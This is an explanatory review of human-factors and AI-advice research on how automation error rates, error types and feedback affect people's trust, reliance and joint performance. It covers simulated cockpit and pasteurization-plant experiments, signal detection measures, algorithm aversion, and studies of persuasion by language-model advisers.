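# How Automation Error Rates Affect Human Trust, Reliance and Performance, from Cockpit Automation to Machine Learning

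## Reliability, trust and reliance: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Automation is any machine or program that does all or part of a task a person could do. Examples include autopilots, smoke alarms, programs that read X-rays and language models that write code, all of which make errors. Human factors is the branch of psychology and engineering that studies people working with machines. Since the 1980s, its researchers have varied how often an automated aid fails and measured how much its operators trust it, how closely they watch it, and how well person and machine perform together. Operators are the people who use, supervise or check the aid. Computer scientists now study much the same questions in people who take advice from machine-learning systems, but often use different terms.

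### An operator and four gauges

A single experiment can illustrate most of the terms. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do several tasks at once in a simulated cockpit. The simulation came from NASA, and Comstock and Arnegard (1992) explain in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* that it doesn't require pilots because the tasks only resemble a flight crew's work. The operator uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, and switches pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Another window shows four gauges whose pointers fluctuate around the centre of the scale. Occasionally a pointer shifts off centre, which counts as a fault.

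In this experiment an automated monitor checked the gauges. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some operators the monitor always detected 14 of them, for others nine, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

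Parasuraman and colleagues defined reliability as the share of faults that the monitor caught, so their two levels were 87.5% and 56.25%. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used the same definition in a follow-up with 40 participants, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. This definition is narrower than the usual one, the share of all cases in which the automation is correct, because it leaves out the long stretches when nothing was wrong and the monitor rightly did nothing. If the ten minutes, with their 16 faults, were divided into sixty ten-second stretches with at most one fault each, the better monitor would be right in 58 of 60 (97%) and the worse one in 53 of 60 (88%). A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a case.

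### Two aids, equally accurate, with different errors

When there is a fault, a detection aid scores a hit if it signals and a miss if it does not. When there is no fault, a signal is a false alarm and no signal is a correct rejection. All the failures in the gauge experiment were misses. Percent correct is the share of cases that are hits or correct rejections, so it does not distinguish misses from false alarms. The table shows two imaginary aids that each check 200 gauge readings, half of them faulty.

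| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 95 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 85% |
| Aid B | 75 | 25 | 5 | 95 | 85% |

An operator using Aid A spends a good part of the shift investigating false alarms. Aid B misses one fault in four, and those faults go undetected unless the operator notices them without the aid.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, separates two properties that percent correct mixes. An aid of this sort usually reduces its evidence to one number, say the distance of the pointer from the centre, and signals when that number passes a threshold. Healthy pointers wobble too, so the numbers for healthy and faulty gauges overlap. A lower threshold brings more hits and also more false alarms. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets of numbers lie, and moving the threshold does not alter it.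 If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where d′ ("d-prime") is the sensitivity and z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean, in standard deviations. Aid A has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, which gives 1.645 + 0.674, or about 2.32. Aid B, with 0.75 and 0.05, comes to 2.32 as well. They could be the same detector at two settings.

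In the table, faults are as common as healthy readings, which is true of hardly any real system. If only 100 of the 2,000 readings were faulty and both aids were unchanged, Aid A's percent correct would fall to 76 and Aid B's would rise to 94. An aid that never signaled would score 95. An accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the base rate, which is how often the event to be detected occurs. The base rate also affects the aid's positive predictive value, which is the share of its alarms that are true.

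### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Earlier research on automation had used "trust" variously to mean a belief, an intention or an action. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defined it as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help an individual reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance, in the broad sense, is the behaviour of using the automation or following its output. An operator may therefore trust an automated monitor and still check the gauges every few seconds. Research on alarms uses a narrower sense of reliance, in which people comply with an alarm that sounds and rely on one that is silent. Current work on AI still distinguishes trust from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on choosing among AI advisers, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and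 reliance as acting on the advice.

Lee and See placed trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, then to intentions and finally to behaviour. Factors other than trust affect the later steps. Operators who trust an aid may have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Under a heavy workload, people may rely on an aid they distrust, as when someone struggling with the joystick and the fuel has no attention to spare for the gauges and leaves them to the monitor. Self-confidence also matters, since people who believe they do a job better by hand have a reason to do so, however good they think the machine is. Reliance also depends on how long checking takes, which can range from a glance at a gauge to as long as it would take to write a long computer-written report oneself. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues,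 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts the bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had people rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Researchers observe or infer reliance. In the gauge experiment, they inferred it from the share of the monitor's misses that the operator caught, which reflects how closely people were watching but also how easy a shifted pointer is to see.

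Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a strong tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those whose answers suggested a weak tendency caught 18.7%. This is the opposite of what the questionnaire would lead one to expect. A change in trust ratings alone is therefore weak evidence that people have changed how they use the machine.

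### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also describe two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. Operators have poor resolution if they trust a monitor that catches nine faults in sixteen about as much as one that catches fourteen. Specificity is whether trust matches the capability of particular parts of the system at particular times. An operator with high specificity might trust the monitor on temperature but not on pressure, or trust it less during the ten minutes when it is performing badly.

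Researchers mostly describe behaviour towards automation with four terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator whatever tasks remain. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty automatic navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

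Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse and attributed many of them to designers who set the threshold without considering the base rate. An operator who ignores such alarms is responding to a design fault. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) focuses more on the operator's choice between doing a task manually and using automation. Some operators do not notice that they have a choice, and others misjudge the value of each option.

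### Origins in the cockpit and the control room

These questions came out of aviation and process control. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked whether cockpit automation had already passed its optimal level. In one case they described, from 1972, an airliner crew near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground. In another, a false stall warning led a crew to abandon a take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Yet they judged the ground proximity warning system a clear success. Pilots complained of its frequent false alarms, but crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically after Congress made it compulsory in 1974. Wiener and Curry also reasoned that operators of very unreliable equipment expect faults and get good at handling them, while very reliable equipment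 seldom fails. They suspected that equipment in between might be the most treacherous because it seems highly reliable and then fails, a guess that later experiments could test.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the more general argument, mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. The operator is left mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner when something has already gone wrong. Taking over also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators of manual plants built by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Bainbridge cited laboratory findings that even highly motivated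 people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the computer is there because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way to judge its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and plant practice, and ran no experiment that varied the failure rate.

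### How AI studies measure the same things

In a typical AI study the participant judges a case, sees a model's answer and settles on a final one. The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. Agreement with wrong advice then serves as the measure of overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues object that a match may be a coincidence, since the person might have given that answer anyway. They therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. That leaves two ratios:

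Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct.

Relative self-reliance is the proportion of cases in which a person kept their original answer, out of all cases in which that answer was right and the advice they then received was wrong.

For example, a person sorts 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake with help from a model that is right on 80. Person and model are both right on 50 reviews and both wrong on 10, and the person keeps those answers. On 30 reviews the person is wrong at first and the model is right. The person switches on 12 of these, so relative AI reliance is 12/30, or 40%. On the last 10 the person is right at first and the model is wrong. The person keeps the right answer on 7, so relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. Agreement rates differ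 from these measures because they also count the answers that person and model shared from the start. The person ends up agreeing with 62 of the model's 80 correct answers (78%) and 13 of its 20 wrong ones (65%), but the advice caused only 3 of those 13 errors. The person's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, still below the model's 80%.

Schemmer and colleagues used the same task with 199 participants and picked the reviews so that the advice was right half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. This means people switched to correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in about 28%. That looks like a general reluctance to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues read the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the program highlighted the words behind its answer, relative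 AI reliance was higher, at 38.87%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was slightly lower, at 69.45%, but the difference was not significant. Average trust hardly differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of seven, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no effect.

A single score can also hide opposite changes in how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice (relative AI reliance) than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but to reject less bad advice (relative self-reliance) than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, participants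 were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

The definition of appropriate reliance is less settled than the arithmetic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define the strict ideal as following advice if and only if it is correct. This is more demanding than calibrated trust, because a person can know how often a system errs without knowing which answers are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues note that if errors are random and people cannot detect them, the best policy is to always follow the system when it is better than the person on average and never when it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when errors have a pattern that people can spot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour and found no agreed metric.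 Twenty used a step-by-step procedure of the kind Schemmer and colleagues recommend, in which people record their own answer before they see the machine's. This is less realistic, since few people do so outside a laboratory, and it may make them cling to their first answer.

These measures are even harder to apply to language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a model's answer can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion, as with advice about a relationship. Neither ratio can be calculated unless each answer can be marked right or wrong. Many people also ask a chatbot before they have formed any view, so there is no first answer to compare with the last.

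## How trust follows the errors people see

If trust is an expectation about a machine, it should change as the machine succeeds and fails. Muir, Moray and Lee studied how it changes in experiments, published between 1992 and 1996, in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Their results remain the usual starting point for research on how trust develops.

### The pasteurization plant

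Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant for a replication and describes the task. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. Operators always control the heating by hand, but they can either type in target flow rates for the pump or switch it to automatic and let the computer match it to the flow of incoming milk. They have to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which shuts down the plant.

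In this design, which follows Muir and Moray's, the experimenter can introduce errors into the pump or its display. A faulty pump delivers 10% more than the operator requested, or an amount that varies randomly around the requested amount. A faulty display distorts the reading in the same two ways, even if the pump is working perfectly. After each run, operators mark on a line how much they trust the pump.

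Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that trust depended mainly on how competent operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less, but preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it.

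Jieun Lee's replication partly supports this finding. When the pump delivered exactly what operators requested, their average trust was 83.8 out of 100 with an accurate display and 74.7 with one that fluctuated at random. Across all the pumps, the difference between the two displays was significant (p = 0.04). Operators therefore trusted a pump that was doing what they asked somewhat less when its display was wrong. Errors in the pump itself had no significant effect on overall trust. However, three of the 12 students let the plant crash and were left out of the analysis, and the remaining nine are too few to show that pump errors do not matter.

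The experiments' results also differ on what trust is based on at each stage. Muir expected people to base trust first on predictability (whether the machine behaves consistently), then on dependability (whether they can count on it), and only later on faith that it will cope with situations they have not yet seen. Muir and Moray found the reverse: faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start. In the replication, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. If Muir and Moray were right, people begin with a belief about the machine that they have had little chance to test.

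### Trust from one trial to the next

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment used larger faults, in which the plant's response differed from the operator's setting by 15% to 35%. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust was lowest when a fault appeared, then began to recover even if the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. John Lee's 1992 dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials.

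Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restate it in a report for the US Air Force. With its coefficients multiplied out, it is:

trust now = 0.570 × trust on the last trial − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault on the last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance on the last trial

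Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is what the operator and the automation achieve together, as a percentage of the best possible. The fault is coded 0 if there is none, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for an error of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. The first term represents inertia, since 57% of the last trial's trust carries over to the present one. According to Moray, whom Raeth and Reising consulted, going back two trials instead of one did not improve the equation's fit.

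Suppose performance has been steady at 80 with no faults, so trust has settled at 9.1. On trial 1 a fault of the largest size appears and performance drops to 60. Trust falls to 0.570 × 9.11 − 0.740 × 4 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 80, or 4.9. The table shows two versions of what happens next. In one, the fault disappears after a single trial and performance returns to normal. In the other, the fault stays, but the operator learns to work around it and performance improves by five points a trial.

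| Trial | Performance (fault on trial 1 only) | Trust | Performance (fault continues) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 9.1 | 80 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9 | 60 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 80 | 8.2 | 65 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 80 | 8.6 | 70 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 8.8 | 75 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 8.9 | 80 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 80 | 9.0 | 80 | 4.8 |

After the brief fault, most of the lost trust returns on the next trial, and the remaining gap then shrinks by 43% with each trial. With the continuing fault, trust falls until trial 3, then rises and settles at about 5.0. Lee and Moray saw this partial recovery. In the equation, it comes entirely from better performance. If performance had stayed at 60, trust would have kept falling to 2.7.

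The equation describes the conditions that Lee and Moray tested and should not be applied far beyond them. For instance, with perfect performance and no faults, it gives a trust score of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. The operators were also inexperienced. Raeth and Reising wanted to predict military pilots' trust, so they replaced the last trial with a weighted average of many earlier moments and added a term for danger. They assumed that experienced pilots give more weight to the distant past and so react less sharply to a new failure. That is plausible, but they tested it only in simulation and did not measure any pilot's trust.

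### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray's second main finding, from 1994, was that operators tend to choose automatic control when their trust in the automation is higher than their confidence in doing the job by hand, and manual control when it is lower. The same loss of trust can therefore change one operator's behavior but not another's. For example, two operators might both rate their trust at 7 out of 10, while one rates their self-confidence at 4 and the other at 6. If a fault cuts their trust to 5, the first will probably leave the pump on automatic and the second will probably take over.

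In John Lee's dissertation, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Some of this success is due to the biases, which allow for operators who favour automatic control whatever happens. In a further experiment, these biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, and the model still worked with different faults.

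People sometimes use automation they know is unreliable, partly because they weigh their trust in it against their confidence in themselves. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, note that participants in the pasteurization studies turned to automatic control when a fault or other condition became too difficult to manage by hand. In such conditions, even automation that often fails can be better than manual control.

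### Inertia and first impressions

Trust often recovers fully after an isolated failure. In two driving-simulator experiments in *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), people repeatedly rated their trust in a self-driving car that could ask them to take over. Their trust grew during the drive, dipped just after a takeover request, and then continued to rise. This resembles the pattern for the brief fault in the table. Other studies have found slower recovery, and Jieun Lee cites work from 1995 in which trust took a long time to rebuild after a fault.

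In the pasteurization equation, a given change in fault or performance moves trust by the same amount in either direction. The equation can still make trust look easier to lose than to gain, as people often say it is. In the example, one bad trial lowered trust by 4.2 points, while another good trial at the starting level would have added nothing because trust had already settled. Some of the apparent imbalance may therefore arise because people start out trusting the machine and have little room to trust it more.

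A harder test is whether trust follows gradual changes in reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, showed 80 people images made up of orange and blue pixels in a ratio of 51 to 49, and asked which colour was more common. An automated assistant recommended an answer, which participants could accept or reject. They learned the correct answer after every image and earned more for greater accuracy. For one group, the assistant was right on 50% of the first 50 images, 60% of the next 50, and so on up to 100%. The other group had the same blocks in reverse order. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

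Trust did not follow the assistant's reliability in either group. Neither trust nor self-confidence changed significantly from one block to the next. The assistant was right 75% of the time for everyone over the whole session, yet people who began with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout than those who began with one that was right only half the time.

Participants might have missed the individual steps because of chance variation. A rise of ten percentage points means one more correct answer in ten, and the number of correct answers in ten from an 80% reliable assistant varies by more than that anyway. But over the session the assistant went from five correct answers in ten to all ten, or the reverse, and participants saw the result of every trial, so they should have been able to notice the overall change.

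Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, and more steeply in the group that began with the perfect assistant. The more often people follow an assistant, the more their accuracy depends on its reliability, so the steeper slope suggests that this group followed it more often, although Holland and Neyedli did not measure reliance directly. They suspect that a good start made people less critical later.

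This conflicts with the pasteurization equation, in which less than 1% of any trial's trust would remain ten trials later. But each trial in the plant was a whole run of the process, and the faults were abrupt. People may respond quickly to a sudden failure but hardly at all to a gradual decline, although neither experiment compared the two.

### Advice from language models

Early research on trust in machine learning dealt largely with accuracy figures. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but that this effect could change once people had seen how accurate the model was in practice. A stated figure may therefore shape trust at the start, before people have their own experience to weigh against it.

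People using a chatbot have to judge its arguments as well as its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a language model's record over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired.

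Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, the model was always right for some participants, always wrong for others and, in some experiments, right half the time for the rest. It agreed with the participant's original answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer. This measures reliance, although the paper's title refers to trust.

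In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students received no feedback. The fifth question in both experiments was one the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to groups with and without feedback, and some saw a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation. This time the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model persuaded people in conversation.

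| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| *Participant unsure (experiments 1 and 2)* | | |
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| *Participant confident and correct (experiment 3)* | | |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on an adviser with a good record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong adviser was even slightly more persuasive than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), though a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

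Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it when they see errors. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of those it disagreed with on the first question and 35% on the fourth. The half-right adviser's rate fell from 77% to 54%, while the always-right adviser's rose from 80% to 95%. The third experiment complicates this conclusion because, among confident participants, feedback reduced the always-wrong adviser's influence from 48% to 21% but increased the always-right adviser's from 38% to 67%. A good record can therefore build reliance when people would otherwise resist. It also made them easier to mislead, since two-thirds of the confident participants who saw feedback on the always-right adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of for a wrong one.

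Self-confidence mattered here, as it did in the pasteurization plant. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 35% of people on the fourth question, where they had felt sure of their own answer. On the fifth, after another error they knew about, it persuaded 61%, probably because they had been unsure of their answer. Only two answers were possible, so participants would have done best by choosing the opposite of what the adviser recommended. Four conversations may be too few to show that an adviser is always wrong, but participants did know that this one was poor. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

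The fourth experiment replaced some of the models with human advisers. Everyone received feedback, and the model was now GPT-5. Across all questions, the models persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. On the last question, models that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for models that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the corresponding figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. One possible reason is that the human advisers explained even correct answers poorly, which undermined the credibility they gained by being right.

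These results have limits. Jones and colleagues told the model to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could, whereas a model that makes an unintentional mistake may argue for it less persuasively. Participants had only five short conversations with the model and were not paid more for correct answers. They might be more careful if they had something to lose, or might learn more over months of use.

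### What people need to know

Trust can follow reliability only if people find out which of the automation's outputs were wrong. In the pasteurization plant they usually could, because the screen showed the pump's flow rate and, in Jieun Lee's version, a running score. Chatbot users often cannot tell which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they do not already know, and that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear. A job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's suggestions, and a historical or personal question may never have a definite answer.

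People's own knowledge can partly take the place of feedback. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback accepted the model's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. They could evidently resist some false arguments, but doing so did not make them more sceptical of the model on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. They may have needed someone else to confirm the error before drawing that conclusion.

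Earlier studies of human advisers show that people can sometimes judge an adviser's quality without feedback. In a 2000 study, people estimated the dates of historical events with help from an adviser who gave a best guess and a range. They learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without ever seeing the correct dates. A very wide range suggests that the adviser is unsure, and an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it. Advice that only picks between two answers gives fewer such clues, and a language model can make a poor answer sound plausible with a good argument.

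Knowing about each error is not enough to keep trust in line with reliability either. Holland and Neyedli's participants saw the correct answer 300 times, but their trust did not follow the assistant's reliability. One difference from the studies where trust did respond is that the assistant's reliability changed gradually. To notice the change, participants would have had to compare its recent record with its earlier one, without a running total. Feedback on single cases may show people that an answer was wrong without making it clear that the system has become worse.

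Automation that hardly ever fails gives people few errors to learn from. Balfe and colleagues studied experienced railway signallers in Britain who supervise a program that sets train routes. The signallers rarely switch it off, but they often step in to change what it does at a particular place. Laboratory studies have generally found that reliability and competence influence trust most, but the signallers' trust depended most on how well they understood what the program was doing and why. The program does not show in advance which route it will set, so signallers have to work that out from experience.

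## Which errors cost the most trust

People can trust two aids differently even when both make the same number of errors. They compare a machine's errors with what they expected of it, and often with how well they could have done the task themselves.

### The perfect automation schema

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments for the US Army in which students searched photographs of open terrain for a camouflaged soldier. They saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each, and about half contained a soldier. Some students expected help from a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being, while others expected to see the previous participant's decisions. The experimenters warned both groups that the help was not perfect.

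Before starting, the students predicted how many errors their helper would make in 200 slides. On average, they expected 14.19 errors from the computer and 46.17 from the person, or accuracy of 93% and 77%. A helper that made 25 errors would therefore make about 11 more than students expected from a computer and about 21 fewer than they expected from a person.

In the main experiments, students made their own decision about each slide before they saw the computer's. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the computer had made. They then chose whether their own decisions or the computer's would count on ten random slides, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an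 aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Dzindolet's group published these experiments in 2002, with nearly 275 participants in all. Students said they favoured automated helpers over human ones, but they were more likely to underuse an automated helper than a human one. The group explained this mismatch with a "perfect automation schema", a set of expectations that machines will be nearly flawless. If people hold these expectations, an error by a machine violates them and counts for more than the same error by a person.

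The students' predictions are direct evidence of their high expectations. The idea that they weighted each error more heavily is an inference, and they gave other reasons for their choice. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some felt their reward should depend on their own work, but this was more common with human helpers (44%) than with automated ones (17%), so it cannot explain why students rejected the machine more often. A student who had made 40 errors to the computer's 20 could expect to lose only about 50 cents by choosing their own decisions, and may have accepted that loss to feel in control.

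*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reported three more studies by the same group, with the same kind of slides. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was undeserved. People may forgive an error more easily when they know its cause, but that knowledge did not help these students tell a good aid from a poor one.

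### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Later research on forecasting found a similar result. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug off the mistake if the detour had been their own idea, but many would stop trusting a satnav that had suggested it.

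In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They used records such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same records. Before the paid part of the study, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and their accuracy, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then made ten more forecasts, with a dollar for each that came within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose in advance whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all ten.

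The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total. Yet people who had seen it make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call this tendency to choose a worse human over a better algorithm "algorithm aversion". It may also lead to worse forecasts outside the laboratory. Their follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer forecasting errors, although firms that are good at forecasting may also be more likely to adopt algorithms.

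Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included making numerical estimates about an image and forecasting how popular songs would be and how attracted people would be to each other.

The perfect automation schema predicts both findings. Algorithm aversion grew when people watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had only a label saying where the advice came from. People who expect machines to be nearly perfect should favour an algorithm they have never seen fail and turn against it once they see it make mistakes.

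The two sets of studies also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues mostly compared it with another person's advice, and people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. In most of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, the alternative was the participant's own forecast. This cannot fully explain the difference, because in one of their studies the alternative was another participant's forecast, and people who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

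The form of the decision may matter as well. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for an all-or-nothing choice that covered ten forecasts, while people who receive advice on a single estimate can move part of the way towards it. The soldier experiments also suggest that this matters. In one version, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, and the aid was right on 60%, 75% or 90% of slides. At all three levels of reliability, students were wrong on about 27% of the slides the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right. These figures suggest that the aid's answers influenced students. They don't show that students relied on the aid too much, as Dzindolet and colleagues conclude, because someone who sensibly followed a 90% reliable aid on every slide would be wrong on all the slides it got wrong. Students who would not stake their coupons on an aid might still let it influence their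 answers on individual slides.

### Early and late errors

There is less evidence on when errors damage trust the most. In the 2006 dissertation *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez complained that researchers had "almost completely ignored" how errors are distributed over time.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-diagnosis aid before it failed, and whether the failure was the first or second they had seen. Failures affected trust, and how uncritically people used the aid, more than correct recommendations did. A long run of good advice may therefore offer limited protection against the effects of a later failure.

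Holland and Neyedli's pixel experiment suggests the opposite, since people trusted the assistant more throughout when its errors came mostly towards the end. But those errors built up gradually, so perhaps no single one stood out as a breakdown. Settling the question would take an experiment that varied only whether the same conspicuous failure came early or late in a session.

### Errors that a person would not have made

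In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested whether errors on easy cases damage trust more than errors on difficult ones. Participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it either missed targets or gave false alarms, and it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials.

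In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on difficult trials, became more willing to report a target themselves, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

A miss on an easy trial does little harm in itself, because the person can see the target without help. The harm came on the difficult trials, where people needed the aid most. In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets had missed none on the difficult trials, yet people rejected it there. They probably assumed that an aid that overlooks an obvious target must be even worse at finding a hidden one. That is usually true of a person, but different things may be difficult for a machine.

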